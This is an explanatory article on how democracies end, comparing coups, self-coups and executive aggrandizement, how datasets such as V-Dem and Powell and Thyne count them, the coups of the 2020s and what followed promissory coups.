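# How executive aggrandizement replaced the classic coup, and whether gradual democratic breakdown still ends in a rupture

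## The ways a democracy can end, and how they are counted

Democratic breakdown is the point at which a country stops meeting a stated minimum for democracy, usually elections that the government can lose. Soldiers can cause a breakdown overnight by arresting the president, while an elected president can cause one over ten years by rewriting the laws on courts, broadcasters and elections. Political scientists have written less about how democracies fail than about why, so they still haven't settled on terms for the different ways it happens.

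The political scientist Nancy Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), defined backsliding as the weakening or removal, led by people in the state, of any of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. Backsliding is a process that can stop before the democracy breaks down. A country may lose its independent courts and much of its free press and still hold elections that the government could lose. Bermeo also counts a coup as backsliding, but of a fast and complete kind. Waldner and Lust (2018), in *Unwelcome Change*, use the word more narrowly, for a series of small changes within a regime, and they count a case only if at least two of the following deteriorate: competition, participation and the accountability of officials.

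Countries often move substantially towards or away from democracy without changing regime. Maerz and colleagues (2021) traced such episodes over 120 years and found that only about 32% ended in a change of regime. The others stopped before reaching that point, or made a democracy more democratic or an autocracy more autocratic.

### Six routes in three pairs

The route by which a democracy ends, meaning who acted and by what means, is separate from both process and outcome. Bermeo described six routes, three in decline since the Cold War and three that had persisted or spread. Each of the older forms can be paired with a successor.

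A coup is an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. In an open-ended coup, the new rulers set no date for giving up power, as in Chile in 1973, when the army under General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Salvador Allende. In a promissory coup, the new rulers present the ouster as a defence of democracy and promise elections, as the coalition that removed President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras did in 2009.

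A coup counts as promissory if the formal takeover statement promised elections and an eventual return to democracy, whatever the coup-makers did later. Bermeo applied this test to 35 coups in democracies between 1958 and 2014 in *Supplemental Material for Nancy Bermeo, "On Democratic Backsliding"* (2016). Haiti's 1991 coup counts as promissory although the military never kept its promise. Thailand's 2006 coup is listed as promissory and its 2014 coup as non-promissory. Egypt's 2013 coup is missing because the list includes only countries that scored +6 or higher on the Polity scale of regimes, which runs from −10 to +10.

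In an executive coup, also known as a self-coup or *autogolpe*, a sitting leader suddenly and illegally seizes extra power. Alberto Fujimori did this in Peru in 1992 by closing Congress and suspending the constitution. Executive aggrandizement is the slower successor, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one by one through votes, laws or decrees. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan put some two dozen constitutional changes to a referendum in 2010, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. Bermeo treats the vote or lawful decree as the defining feature of aggrandizement because it lets the leader claim a democratic mandate for each step.

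The last pair concerns elections. Election-day fraud is open cheating at the polls, such as stuffing ballot boxes or falsifying the count. Strategic electoral manipulation tilts the contest long before polling day in ways that do not look like fraud, such as keeping an opposition candidate off the ballot or packing the electoral commission. It often accompanies aggrandizement, and the same measure can count as both. For example, Rafael Correa's government in Ecuador changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. Bermeo discusses these changes under aggrandizement, but they fit her account of manipulation just as well.

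| Route | Who acts | How fast | How legally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended coup | Soldiers or other state elites, against the executive | Hours or days | Illegal and overt |
| Promissory coup | The same, often with support from judges, legislators and crowds | Hours or days, with elections months or years later | Illegal, but framed as a rescue of legality |
| Executive coup | The elected leader, against the other institutions | One sweep | Illegal; suspends the constitution outright |
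| Executive aggrandizement | The elected leader, usually with a legislative majority or friendly courts | Years | Through votes, laws and decrees |
| Election-day fraud | The governing side and its agents at the polls | About a day | Plainly illegal |
| Strategic manipulation | The governing side, through laws, money and administration | Months or years before the vote | Rarely an obvious violation |

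### The disputed border between a self-coup and aggrandizement

Speed and legality distinguish an executive coup from aggrandizement, but the two criteria can conflict. In 2007, 82% of Ecuadorian voters endorsed Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly. Once elected, the assembly forced the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. In Tunisia in July 2021, President Kais Saied dismissed parliament himself. Both countries abruptly lost a working legislature. Bermeo classifies Ecuador as a case of aggrandizement because the change came through votes. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups called Colpus, classify Tunisia as a self-coup in an article that *Asia Times* republished in December 2024.

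Chin and Wright require a concrete, observable and illegal act by the leader against other people in the regime. They leave out Evo Morales's evasion of Bolivia's term limits in 2017 because the courts approved it. They include failed attempts, such as President Yoon Suk Yeol's few hours of martial law in South Korea in December 2024 and Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the result of the 2020 American election. They count 46 cases involving democratically elected leaders since 1945.

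Bermeo uses a much stricter rule, which requires the leader to suspend the constitution outright. By Chin and Wright's figures, only about one in five self-coup leaders suspends or annuls it. Her five cases from the 1990s come from an earlier edition of Marshall and Marshall's *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (2016). The codebook reserves "auto-coup" for a leader who subverts the constitutional order and then imposes an autocratic regime, so Yoon's attempt could not qualify.

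These choices lead to opposite conclusions about executive coups. Bermeo found a single one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger, and described the form as declining, while Chin and Wright place a third of all their cases in the decade before December 2024 and describe it as rising. The definitions explain part of the gap, and so do the dates, since Bermeo's count stops roughly when Chin and Wright's busiest decade begins.

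In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) tried to identify self-coups more reliably by merging eight earlier datasets, which disagreed even about where and when self-coups had happened, and adding original research. He counted an event as a self-coup if it was sudden and illegal and the incumbent was directly involved. He found 147 such events between 1950 and 2022, and another 90 candidates that did not fully qualify. With so many borderline cases, a small change in the criteria could change the total considerably.

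One response is to put sudden and gradual expansions of a sitting leader's power into one category, as Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) do in *Incumbent takeovers*. They argue that the two share a purpose and many methods, and that a long takeover often moves a country from one type of regime to another, as Hugo Chávez's did in Venezuela. Their dataset records speed instead of using it to decide which cases to include. It gives the year each takeover began, how long it took and how long it lasted.

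In *Coup with Adjectives*, Marsteintredet and Malamud (2019) worry that "coup" is being stretched to cover gradual or lawful changes, in phrases such as "slow-motion coup" and "constitutional coup". They suggest that writers widened the concept as real coups became scarce. They define a coup strictly as the illegal overthrow of a government by *other* state actors, which excludes a leader's attack on parliament. The label also affects policy, because the United States must suspend foreign aid to a recipient that has a coup, and a lawful impeachment should not trigger that suspension.

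### Lists of dated events

Researchers count these things in two quite different ways. The first is to list acts, each with a date and a perpetrator. Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), compiled the coup list that Bermeo used for her figures on frequency, and their rules show what such a list captures:

- The target must be the chief executive. A mutiny over rations does not count, and neither does a purge of the cabinet.
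- The perpetrators must belong to the state, as soldiers or civilian officials. Foreigners may help, so Iran in 1953 qualifies. They may not take the lead, which excludes the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979.
- The act must be illegal and visible. A Thai general who publicly advised the prime minister to resign in 2008 broke no law, and plots or rumours of plots stay off the list because governments have reasons to invent them.
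- The coup succeeds if its makers hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for three, so theirs was a failure.

After a coup attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026, Powell and Thyne recorded it provisionally and gave themselves a week to code the outcome.

Starting from fourteen earlier datasets, Powell and Thyne examined 1,259 alleged coups and rejected more than 800 under these rules. They could not verify some of these, and others turned out to be plots, rebel offensives or popular protests. They also dropped 52 self-coups and similar events because the leader carried them out. Their list therefore leaves out the ways an elected leader can end a democracy from within.

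Coup totals from different lists are hard to compare because compilers use different criteria. Marshall and Marshall count a coup as successful only if it lasts a month, while Powell and Thyne require a week. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, including 281 conspiracies that Powell and Thyne would exclude.

### Scores that rise and fall

The second method is to grade every country every year and track how the grade changes. The largest such effort is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Electoral Democracy Index covers the quality of elections and the freedoms of expression and association around them. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive by courts and legislature, the rule of law and civil liberties. Both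 run from 0 to 1.

V-Dem separates real decline from noise by identifying autocratization episodes. According to Nord, Altman and colleagues' *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), an episode begins when a country's score on the Electoral Democracy Index falls by more than 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the falls add up to more than 0.1. By default, the project's software, *get_eps*, closes an episode after a recovery of 0.03 in one year or 0.1 in total, or after five years without further decline. The choice of index affects the study of aggrandizement because a leader who weakens only the courts and the legislature lowers the Liberal Democracy Index, but the rules record no episode until the damage reaches elections, the media or associations.

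V-Dem also sorts countries into four regime types. Nord and colleagues give these numbers for the end of 2025:

| Regime type | What it requires | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, plus effective checks on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedoms of expression and association | 56 |
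| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive, but too little freedom or fairness | 57 |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 |

Under this scheme, a democracy breaks down when it crosses from electoral democracy into electoral autocracy or below. V-Dem places countries in a grey zone when they are so close to that line that the margin of error extends across it. In 2025, thirteen countries were in the grey zone on the democratic side, including Kenya and Nigeria, and eight on the autocratic side, including Mexico. The best estimate was 87 democracies, but the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. When a country drifts slowly across the line, the recorded year of breakdown may be partly a result of measurement error.

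Expert judgement also leads projects to disagree. Waldner and Lust report that the main indicators agree well on how democratic a country is, with correlations of about 0.85, but poorly on whether it is changing, where the average correlation among five indicators is 0.33. One of the five shows movement towards autocracy in under 3% of cases and another in over 11%.

### One country, two records

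The two methods can produce different records of the same history. Suppose a country starts at 0.60 on the Electoral Democracy Index and loses 0.02 a year for four years as the government pressures broadcasters and the electoral commission. In the fifth year the president cancels an election, and the score drops from 0.52 to 0.37. A list of self-coups would have one entry, dated to a day in year five, while V-Dem would record an episode that began in year one. If the president had not cancelled the election and the slow losses had continued, the list would have no entry, and V-Dem would recognise the episode only in year six, when the total loss passed 0.1. It would still date the start to year one.

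The two kinds of record also diverge in real cases. Saied dismissed Tunisia's parliament in July 2021, but the country's steepest fall on the Liberal Democracy Index came in 2022. A steep fall can also happen without a coup. Nord and colleagues attribute the United States' decline in 2025 to executive aggrandizement, and they find only six larger one-year drops since 2000. Five of those involved military coups, and the other involved Tunisia's self-coup.

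## Why coups against democracies became rarer, and what the 2020s changed

Democracies faced a much greater risk of a coup in the 1960s than they do today. Bermeo used Powell and Thyne's list of coups to calculate the percentage of democracies that faced a coup attempt between 1950 and 2014, which accounts for growth in the number of democracies. The percentage fell to a thirty-year low after 1995 and rose slightly towards 2010, but stayed well below its 1960s level. Successful coups against democracies almost disappeared in the early 2000s, then became slightly more common.

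Bermeo found a similar fall in executive coups. She counted five in the 1990s: Alberto Fujimori's in Peru (1992), Levon Ter-Petrosian's in Armenia and Alyaksandr Lukashenka's in Belarus (both 1995), Frederick Chiluba's in Zambia (1996) and René Préval's in Haiti (1999). She counted only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. So few cases are weak evidence of a trend, and Chin and Wright's broader count shows a rise instead, with about 15 self-coups by elected leaders in the decade before December 2024, compared with four or five per decade before that. Because the number of democracies has grown, the risk to each one rose by less than the number of self-coups did.

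As coups declined, elected leaders came to do most of the damage to democracies. In *Polarization versus Democracy*, Svolik (2019) examined the 197 times between 1973 and 2018 that Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, lowered a country's status from Free or Partly Free. He attributed 88 to takeovers by elected leaders and 46 to military coups. Before the 1990s, takeovers were only slightly more common than coups, but since the 2000s they have made up four in five breakdowns. Svolik uses "breakdown" loosely, since a country that drops from Free to Partly Free, as Hungary did in 2019, may still hold elections that the government could lose.

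*Keeping the Democratic Façade* (Lührmann and Lindberg 2018) sorts the 62 autocratization episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2016 by how leaders obtained and enlarged their power. The table combines the paper's four categories into two, sudden and gradual, with numbers calculated from its percentages. In a sudden episode, someone took power illegally, or a lawful leader greatly exceeded the office's legal powers. In a gradual one, a lawful leader changed the office's formal powers slightly or not at all.

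| Episodes beginning | Sudden | Gradual | Gradual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 1945 | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| 1946 to 1990 | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 1991 to 2016 | 12 | 21 | 63% |

In a later contribution to Aydın-Düzgit, Daly and colleagues' *Post–Cold War Democratic Declines* (2019), Lührmann and Lindberg attributed more than two-thirds of the 75 episodes of autocratization since 1994 to elected incumbents. Only 47 of those episodes affected democracies, so the two-thirds figure also covers countries that were already undemocratic.

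### A larger share is not the same as a higher rate

Executive takeovers can make up a larger share of democratic breakdowns without becoming more common. Suppose a group of democracies suffers eight coups and four takeovers in one decade, then two coups and four takeovers in the next. Takeovers go from 4 of 12 breakdowns to 4 of 6, so their share doubles from 33% to 67%. Yet leaders are no more likely to carry out a takeover than before, and the total number of breakdowns has halved. If the number of democracies had also doubled, the average democracy's risk of a takeover would have halved.

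Svolik's four in five is a share, so it doesn't show whether takeovers have become more frequent. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao 2022) estimated the rates separately, using 235 spells of democracy between 1920 and 2019. It found that since 2000, a democracy's yearly chance of falling to a military coup has been 0.9 percentage points lower, and its chance of a takeover by its own executive 0.6 points higher. Overall, democracies became very slightly safer. The share of takeovers therefore rose both because takeovers became more likely and because coups became less likely.

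Lührmann and Lindberg's figures also point to a real increase in gradual episodes, from two in 45 years to 21 in 26 years. That is about eighteen times as many per year, and the number of democracies did not grow nearly that fast. The figures are weaker evidence that sudden seizures declined. There were 10 in the earlier period and 12 in the later, shorter one, so they became rarer only relative to the number of democracies, if at all. The difference from Bermeo's results probably comes from the definition of democracy, since V-Dem's standard excludes many of the elected governments that soldiers overthrew during the Cold War.

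### Why coups declined

Researchers have proposed several causes for the decline, and each implies something about when and where coups should have become rarer.

Donors now often cut aid after soldiers remove an elected government. Bermeo cites strong evidence from the political scientists Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans that these sanctions reduced the number of coups. Sanctions would also explain why ambitious politicians turned to other methods, since a leader who packs a court by statute does not trigger them. Ken Godfrey, director of the European Partnership for Democracy, noted in his reply to Lührmann and Lindberg that the usual penalties depend on watershed moments such as coups and stolen elections.

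The timing fits less well because, by Bermeo's account, the success rate of coups began to fall during the Cold War, before donors routinely punished coup-makers. Donors also relax sanctions when they need a government's help with security, and she suggested that the war on terror might explain the small rise in successful coups before 2015. Penalties for self-coups look weaker still. In an illustrative analysis, Goldsmith found that countries receiving more aid after a self-coup tended to be less likely to hold competitive elections. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with donors using aid to force a return to democracy.

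Another explanation is the end of the Cold War. GZERO Media's *Coups ain't what they used to be* (2022) attributes part of the decline to it because the superpowers became less interested in overthrowing governments they disliked. This fits the low point after 1995 but, again, not the earlier fall in successful coups. Coups also don't need a superpower's backing. When General Abdourahamane Tchiani seized power in Niger in 2023, he blamed the government for corruption and for failing to contain jihadist insurgents.

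Wealth is the clearest guide to where coups happen. Brownlee and Miao estimate that an average democracy with an income of $1,000 per person, excluding oil and mineral revenue, has a slightly better than one-in-three chance of surviving for twenty years. The chance rises to 60% at $5,000, 75% at $10,000 and 97% at $20,000. If the risk is spread evenly over the twenty years, the yearly chance of breakdown is about 2.5% at $5,000 and 0.15% at $20,000.

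Wealth seems to protect democracies more reliably from military coups than from takeovers by elected leaders. Brownlee and Miao found that, as of September 2022, democracies richer than Argentina was in 1975 still appeared safe from coups, although Thailand's 2014 coup was a near exception. Takeovers had already ended democracy above that income level in Turkey and the Maldives. As democracies grow richer, takeovers should therefore make up a larger share of breakdowns. But wealth cannot explain the whole decline in coups, because many countries that became democracies in the 1990s were poor, which should have made coups against democracies more common.

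Age may also protect democracies more against coups than against incumbent takeovers. In an earlier article, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), Svolik modelled the two risks separately and found that they have different causes and change differently over a democracy's life. Lührmann and Lindberg summarise Svolik's work as showing that the risk of a military coup in new democracies has declined over time, while the danger from the incumbent remains.

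The last proposed cause is fear of failure. Plotters need other units to join them or stand aside, and officers who back a losing coup risk prison or death, so a run of failures should discourage the next attempt. Attempts and successes did fall together, which fits this explanation but also fits almost any other explanation of the decline. The 2020s provide a sharper test, which is whether attempts return once coups start to succeed again.

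### The coups of the 2020s

Soldiers overthrew Mali's elected president in August 2020, and there were seven coup attempts worldwide in 2021. The table below applies Powell and Thyne's definition to coups reported between January 2020 and August 2026. It is not their own tally, and they announced in August 2026 that updates would substantially revise their data. The middle column covers elected governments whose democratic standing was in doubt, such as Myanmar's, where the constitution reserved a quarter of parliamentary seats for the army.

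| Year | Against a democracy | Against an elected government of doubtful standing | Against an autocracy | Successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | Mali (succeeded) | None | 1 / 1 |
| 2021 | Niger (failed) | Myanmar (succeeded) | Chad, Mali, Guinea and Sudan in October (succeeded); Sudan in September (failed) | 5 / 7 |
| 2022 | Burkina Faso in January (succeeded); São Tomé and Príncipe (failed) | Guinea-Bissau (failed) | Burkina Faso in September (succeeded) | 2 / 4 |
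| 2023 | Niger (succeeded) | None | Gabon (succeeded) | 2 / 2 |
| 2024 | Bolivia (failed) | None | None | 0 / 1 |
| 2025 | None | Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau (succeeded); Benin (failed) | None | 2 / 3 |
| 2026, to August | None | None | Niger (failed) | 0 / 1 |
| **Total** | **2 / 5** | **4 / 6** | **6 / 8** | **12 / 19** |

The table leaves out rebel offensives, alleged plots and self-coups such as those in Tunisia and South Korea. It also leaves out confused fighting in Sierra Leone and Guinea-Bissau in late 2023, which the governments called attempted coups. Chad's inclusion is debatable because President Idriss Déby had just died fighting rebels when the army dissolved the government and installed his son. With Chad included, the table has eleven successful coups in Africa, the same total the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached in December 2025.

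Several of these events barely concern democracy. In Gabon, the presidential guard removed Ali Bongo, whose family had ruled for 56 years, just after officials declared him the winner of the 2023 election. Gabon is also much richer than the Sahel countries, but its wealth comes largely from oil, which Brownlee and Miao exclude when they measure how wealth protects democracy. Five of the eight attempts against autocracies targeted governments that a recent coup had installed. The second coup came nine months after the first in Mali and eight months after the first in Burkina Faso.

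In *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes how one coup leads to another. A junta takes power promising to defeat an insurgency, concentrates authority in a few senior officers and then fails to improve security. Junior officers and frontline soldiers bear the losses but have little say in how the army fights. In Niger, soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied in 2025 over living conditions and supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. The men who tried to seize the capital in August 2026 would have replaced one military government with another. They included frontline soldiers from the south-west, where Islamic State fighters had inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses.

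The coups of late 2025 are harder to classify. In October an elite army unit in Madagascar joined weeks of protests and ousted President Andry Rajoelina. In November soldiers in Guinea-Bissau announced that they had taken control, a day before election results were due. Both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main opponent had claimed victory. ADF, a military magazine about Africa, describes both as coups against elected governments. The Council on Foreign Relations, however, calls the one in Guinea-Bissau a "ceremonial coup", reflecting suspicions that Embaló had helped to stage it, which would make it a self-coup.

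In February 2026 the Cline Center released a dataset that wrongly marked Guinea-Bissau's coup as a conspiracy, and it withdrew the file a week later. Corrections to older events have been far more numerous. The center's main updates of 2025 and 2026 added 161 events in total. Of these, 113 came from re-examining other researchers' lists, including 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. A small change in the number of coups between decades can therefore result from coding decisions.

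In December 2025 soldiers in Benin tried to seize power and failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened, according to ADF. It was the third attempt in Africa in eight weeks, which DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) called "a new dimension even for Africa's recent history". The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Benin's plotters were fully aware of the favourable climate in the region when they acted. That supports the idea that success elsewhere weakens the fear of failure, as does the overall record. Twelve of the 19 attempts succeeded, or 63%, compared with 54% of the completed and failed coups that the Cline Center lists since 1945. But the numbers are small, and attempts did not keep increasing after the five successes in 2021. There were four in 2022 and no more than three in any year after that. Nigeria's intervention may also make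 plotters elsewhere in the region more cautious.

The Sahel coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger weaken the case for sanctions as a lasting deterrent. All three countries depended heavily on foreign aid, so their officers should have been especially wary of losing it. In Niger, Tchiani later dissolved the political parties and in 2025 became transitional president, which allAfrica describes as extending military rule to at least 2030. Wealth is a better explanation, because all the countries where coups succeeded, apart from Gabon, were poor or lower-middle-income.

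The case that coups against democracies have returned depends mainly on counting Mali, Myanmar, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau as democracies. Brownlee and Miao list 28 democratic breakdowns between 2000 and 2019. At least 18 were takeovers, so coups caused at most ten, or about one every two years. Since 2020, two coups have succeeded against clear democracies, in Burkina Faso and Niger, or about one every three years. Including the other four countries raises the rate to almost one a year. This broader count is probably the better comparison, because Brownlee and Miao also used generous criteria, treating 122 countries as democratic at some point between 2000 and 2019. By that count, successful coups against democracies have become roughly twice as common as in those two decades, although they remain concentrated in a small group of poor countries.

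### Has backsliding increased at all?

It is easy to tell when soldiers have arrested a president, but deciding whether a government has intimidated its broadcasters takes judgement. If the experts who make such judgements became more pessimistic over time, they would record more gradual declines but the same number of coups. Aggrandizement's share of the total would then rise even if leaders behaved no worse than before.

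In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined indicators that require little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that expert ratings might have fallen because experts' bias had changed, but acknowledged that leaders might have moved to subtler methods that countable indicators miss. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other members of the V-Dem project replied that such indicators cover only part of democracy and can be biased themselves, and that there was little sign of experts becoming harsher.

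Lührmann and Lindberg note that about half of V-Dem's indicators record facts from sources such as constitutions, and that typically five experts rate each of the others. A statistical model combines the ratings and estimates the uncertainty of the result. Almost every episode Lührmann and Lindberg identified remained visible after they allowed for that uncertainty. But the estimate mainly reflects how much the experts disagree with one another, so this check guards against random error much better than against a shared change of mood. If all five experts became gloomier together, the model would show a decline with little uncertainty.

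The share of democratic declines counted as gradual also depends on how researchers define the category. Tsveta Petrova, a political scientist at Columbia University who also contributed to the work by Aydın-Düzgit and colleagues, objected that it seemed to be a catch-all for anything other than an invasion, a military coup or a self-coup. If so, the claim that most modern declines are gradual is close to true by definition. She cited Poland, where the governing Law and Justice party politicised the media and took control of the body that appoints judges within two years, openly and by changing formal rules. She argued that specialists on the region would call that neither clandestine nor especially gradual.

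Brownlee and Miao are sceptical in a different way. They use V-Dem scores to measure backsliding and accept that it has spread, but deny that it has made democracies more likely to break down. They point out that Freedom House counted 116 electoral democracies at the start of the 2010s and 115 at the end. Their evidence stops in 2019, and V-Dem's scores have worsened since. According to Nord and colleagues, 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. The average country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak, and the fall has been statistically significant only since 2020. Brownlee and Miao could therefore have been right about the period they studied even if the risk has risen since.

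The more dramatic headlines depend on weighting countries by population. Nord and colleagues find that, weighted this way, the level of democracy has fallen 30% since 2003, returning to its 1978 level for the average person. Tom Gerald Daly, another contributor to Aydın-Düzgit and colleagues, defends focusing on large countries such as India, Brazil and the United States because their decline could damage democracy as a global norm. That is a good reason to weight by population when measuring the harm, but measuring how often democracies break down requires counting each country once. On that basis, the decline in V-Dem's data is real but much smaller.

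## Promissory coups: the promise of elections and what follows

Soldiers who overthrow an elected government now usually promise to hold new elections. By Bermeo's count, these promissory coups rose from 35% of successful coups in democracies before 1990 to 85% afterwards. Her list of cases gives slightly different figures for the earlier period (8 of 22, or 36%, in its entries and 7 of 21 in its summary), but the contrast is the same.

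Most of the change occurred because coups without a promise of elections nearly disappeared. Bermeo lists 14 such coups between 1958 and 1989, including six whose leaders announced revolutionary rule by the army, and only two between 1990 and 2014. Promissory coups rose only from eight in the first 32 years to 11 in the next 25. Because there were many more democracies in the later period, the average democracy probably faced no greater risk of a promissory coup than before.

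### How the promise works

A promissory coup usually targets an elected government that has lost support or bent the rules itself. This gives the plotters allies who would not back a dictatorship. In surveys across 39 African countries, 56% of people who opposed military rule said they would still support a coup if elected leaders abused their power.

The coup-makers present the removal as a rescue of democracy. The general who led Haiti's 1991 coup called it "a correction of the democratic process". Civilian institutions can make such claims more believable. In Honduras in 2009, the Supreme Court sided with the army. The coalition behind the coup also included the National Party, which won the next election.

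Coup-makers then set a timetable for elections, partly to limit foreign penalties. Bermeo argues that they promise elections precisely to avoid or reduce the aid cuts that often follow a coup. Marinov and Goemans found that after the Cold War, the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold competitive elections after coups, which is consistent with coup-makers trying to satisfy donors.

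Coup leaders can easily announce a timetable for elections. Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013. Within days, the interim government published a clear schedule for a return to democracy, and Western governments reacted mildly. Less than a year later, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi won 97% of the vote in an election that no major opposition party contested, according to Good Authority, a political science website.

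The new rulers can shape the election during the transition. In Fiji, Frank Bainimarama, who led the 2006 coup, ruled by decree for more than seven years before he stood for election. In Madagascar, neither the leader of the 2009 coup nor the president he had ousted could run, so each side put up a surrogate. The coup leader's surrogate won with 54% of the vote.

### What followed twelve promissory coups

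Bermeo traced what happened after 12 successful promissory coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012. She included Fiji's 2000 coup, although her list codes it as non-promissory. In Haiti, the coup-makers never held the promised election, and President Jean-Bertrand Aristide returned to office in 1994 only after an international intervention.

Elections followed the other 11 coups, after waits of between five months in Honduras and more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and, after its 2006 coup, Fiji. These figures depend on which elections count, because coup-makers can hold the elections they promised years before voters have a real choice. Yahya Jammeh, who led Gambia's 1994 coup, organised sham elections in 1996 and 1997 before winning a vote in 2001 that foreign observers judged free and fair.

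The coup-makers or their favoured candidates won half of the elections that Western observers rated acceptable. These winners may have benefited from the coup-makers' control of the transition, but some may also have been popular. Deciding who counts as the coup-makers' candidate takes judgement. Bermeo counts Mali's 2013 election as a win for the coup side because the military had long favoured the winner, Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta (overthrown by soldiers in 2020), although he had briefly joined a coalition against the coup. There are so few elections that reclassifying one would noticeably change the proportion.

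Victories by the coup-makers' opponents rarely brought better democracy either. Opponents won after coups in Lesotho, Niger, Pakistan, Thailand and Guinea-Bissau, but only Lesotho's record on political and civil rights improved substantially, and Freedom House raised its rating from Partly Free to Free in 2003. Where the coup side won, no country had regained its earlier level of freedom when Bermeo wrote, though it was too early to judge Fiji after its 2014 election. Her comparison cannot show what would have happened without the coups, since some of the ousted governments might have become less democratic. But the coup-makers had promised to improve democracy, and only one of the 12 coups was clearly followed by an improvement.

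The coalition that removed Thaksin Shinawatra's elected government in Thailand in September 2006 kept its promise to hold free elections, which took place in December 2007. Thaksin's allies won, and the coalition let them take office. In May 2014 the military seized power again, without promising elections. The need to placate donors doesn't easily explain the difference, because Thailand did not depend heavily on aid in either year. A simpler explanation is that the generals had good reason not to offer another fair election after an earlier one had returned their opponents to power.

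### Can a coup help democracy?

Some political scientists argue that coups can make democracy possible, particularly when they remove dictators. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) cite Portugal, where a 1974 coup ended a long-standing autocracy. They argue that popular mobilisation affects what follows a coup, which may help explain why some coups lead to democracy and others to a new dictatorship.

Marinov and Goemans studied successful coups against all kinds of government. They found that most coups before the Cold War ended in 1991 installed leaders who stayed in power, while most later ones led to competitive elections within five years. This is compatible with Bermeo's bleaker findings, because Marinov and Goemans measured whether an election took place, while Bermeo also asked who won and whether rights recovered. Honduras voted within five months of its coup but had not regained its earlier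 level of freedom when Bermeo wrote.

In *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, Thyne and Powell (2016) studied only authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2008. They expected successful coups to promote democracy because new leaders need legitimacy and economic growth. They expected failed coups to help as well, by showing rulers that they must reform to survive. Their results strongly supported the idea that coups promote democratisation, especially in states otherwise least likely to democratise.

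Sceptics reply that coups against dictators more often produce another dictatorship. The figures below cover successful coups against dictatorships.

| Period | Led to democracy within two years | Led to a new dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1989 | 14% | 56% |
| 1990 to 2015 | 40% | 50% |

The remaining coups mostly replaced the leader without changing the regime. Democracy followed coups much more often after the Cold War, but that does not prove that the coups caused it. Military dictatorships suffer more coups than other dictatorships and are also more likely to democratise, so coups and democratisation could occur together even if coups had no effect.

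To deal with this problem, the sceptics compared each of 285 dictatorships with itself, testing whether it was more likely to become a democracy in the year of a coup or the two years after than at other times. Since the Cold War it has been somewhat more likely, but the difference is not statistically significant. The link between coups and a new dictatorship is statistically significant both during and since the Cold War. Failed coups offer little support for Thyne and Powell's second argument, since only 6% of them led to democracy.

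The political scientist Michael Miller objected that this method discards the most relevant cases. If a junta seizes power and hands over to an elected government 18 months later, its whole time in office falls shortly after a coup. The regime has no other years for comparison, so it adds nothing to the estimate. Sixteen short-lived regimes since 1990 are excluded this way, and eight of them gave way to democracy. Comparing years within each country, instead of within each regime, restores most of these cases and produces a positive link between coups and democracy.

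Those eight cases also show why it matters what kind of government the coup removed. In four of them, the coup had ended a democracy: Thailand in 1991 and 2006, Sierra Leone in 1997 and Mali in 2012. At best, those countries regained what the coup had taken away. In the other four, the coup had removed an autocratic government: Haiti in 1988, Guinea-Bissau in the early 2000s, Egypt in 2011 and Niger in 2010. Soldiers later overthrew an elected government in all four countries: Haiti in 1991, Guinea-Bissau in 2012, Egypt in 2013 and Niger in 2023. Portugal shows that democracy can last after a coup against a dictator, but it is little guide to the prospects of a country whose soldiers have just removed an elected government.

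### Promises made since 2020

The table below covers seven countries where soldiers took power between 2020 and 2025. The second column uses the earlier classification of the 2020s coups.

| Country and coup | Government removed | Promised end of the transition | Position in late 2026 | Did the coup leader stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 | Elected, of doubtful standing | Early 2022, after 18 months | No election; leader's mandate runs to 2030 | No vote yet |
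| Guinea, September 2021 | Autocracy | End of 2024 | Presidential election in December 2025 | Yes, and won |
| Burkina Faso, January and September 2022 | Democracy, then the first junta | July 2024 | Election put off until 2029 | No vote yet |
| Niger, July 2023 | Democracy | August 2026 at the latest | Military rule set to last until at least 2030 | No vote yet |
| Gabon, August 2023 | Autocracy | August 2025 | Presidential election in April 2025 | Yes, and won |
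| Madagascar, October 2025 | Elected, of doubtful standing | Presidential vote before the end of 2027 | No official calendar | No vote yet |
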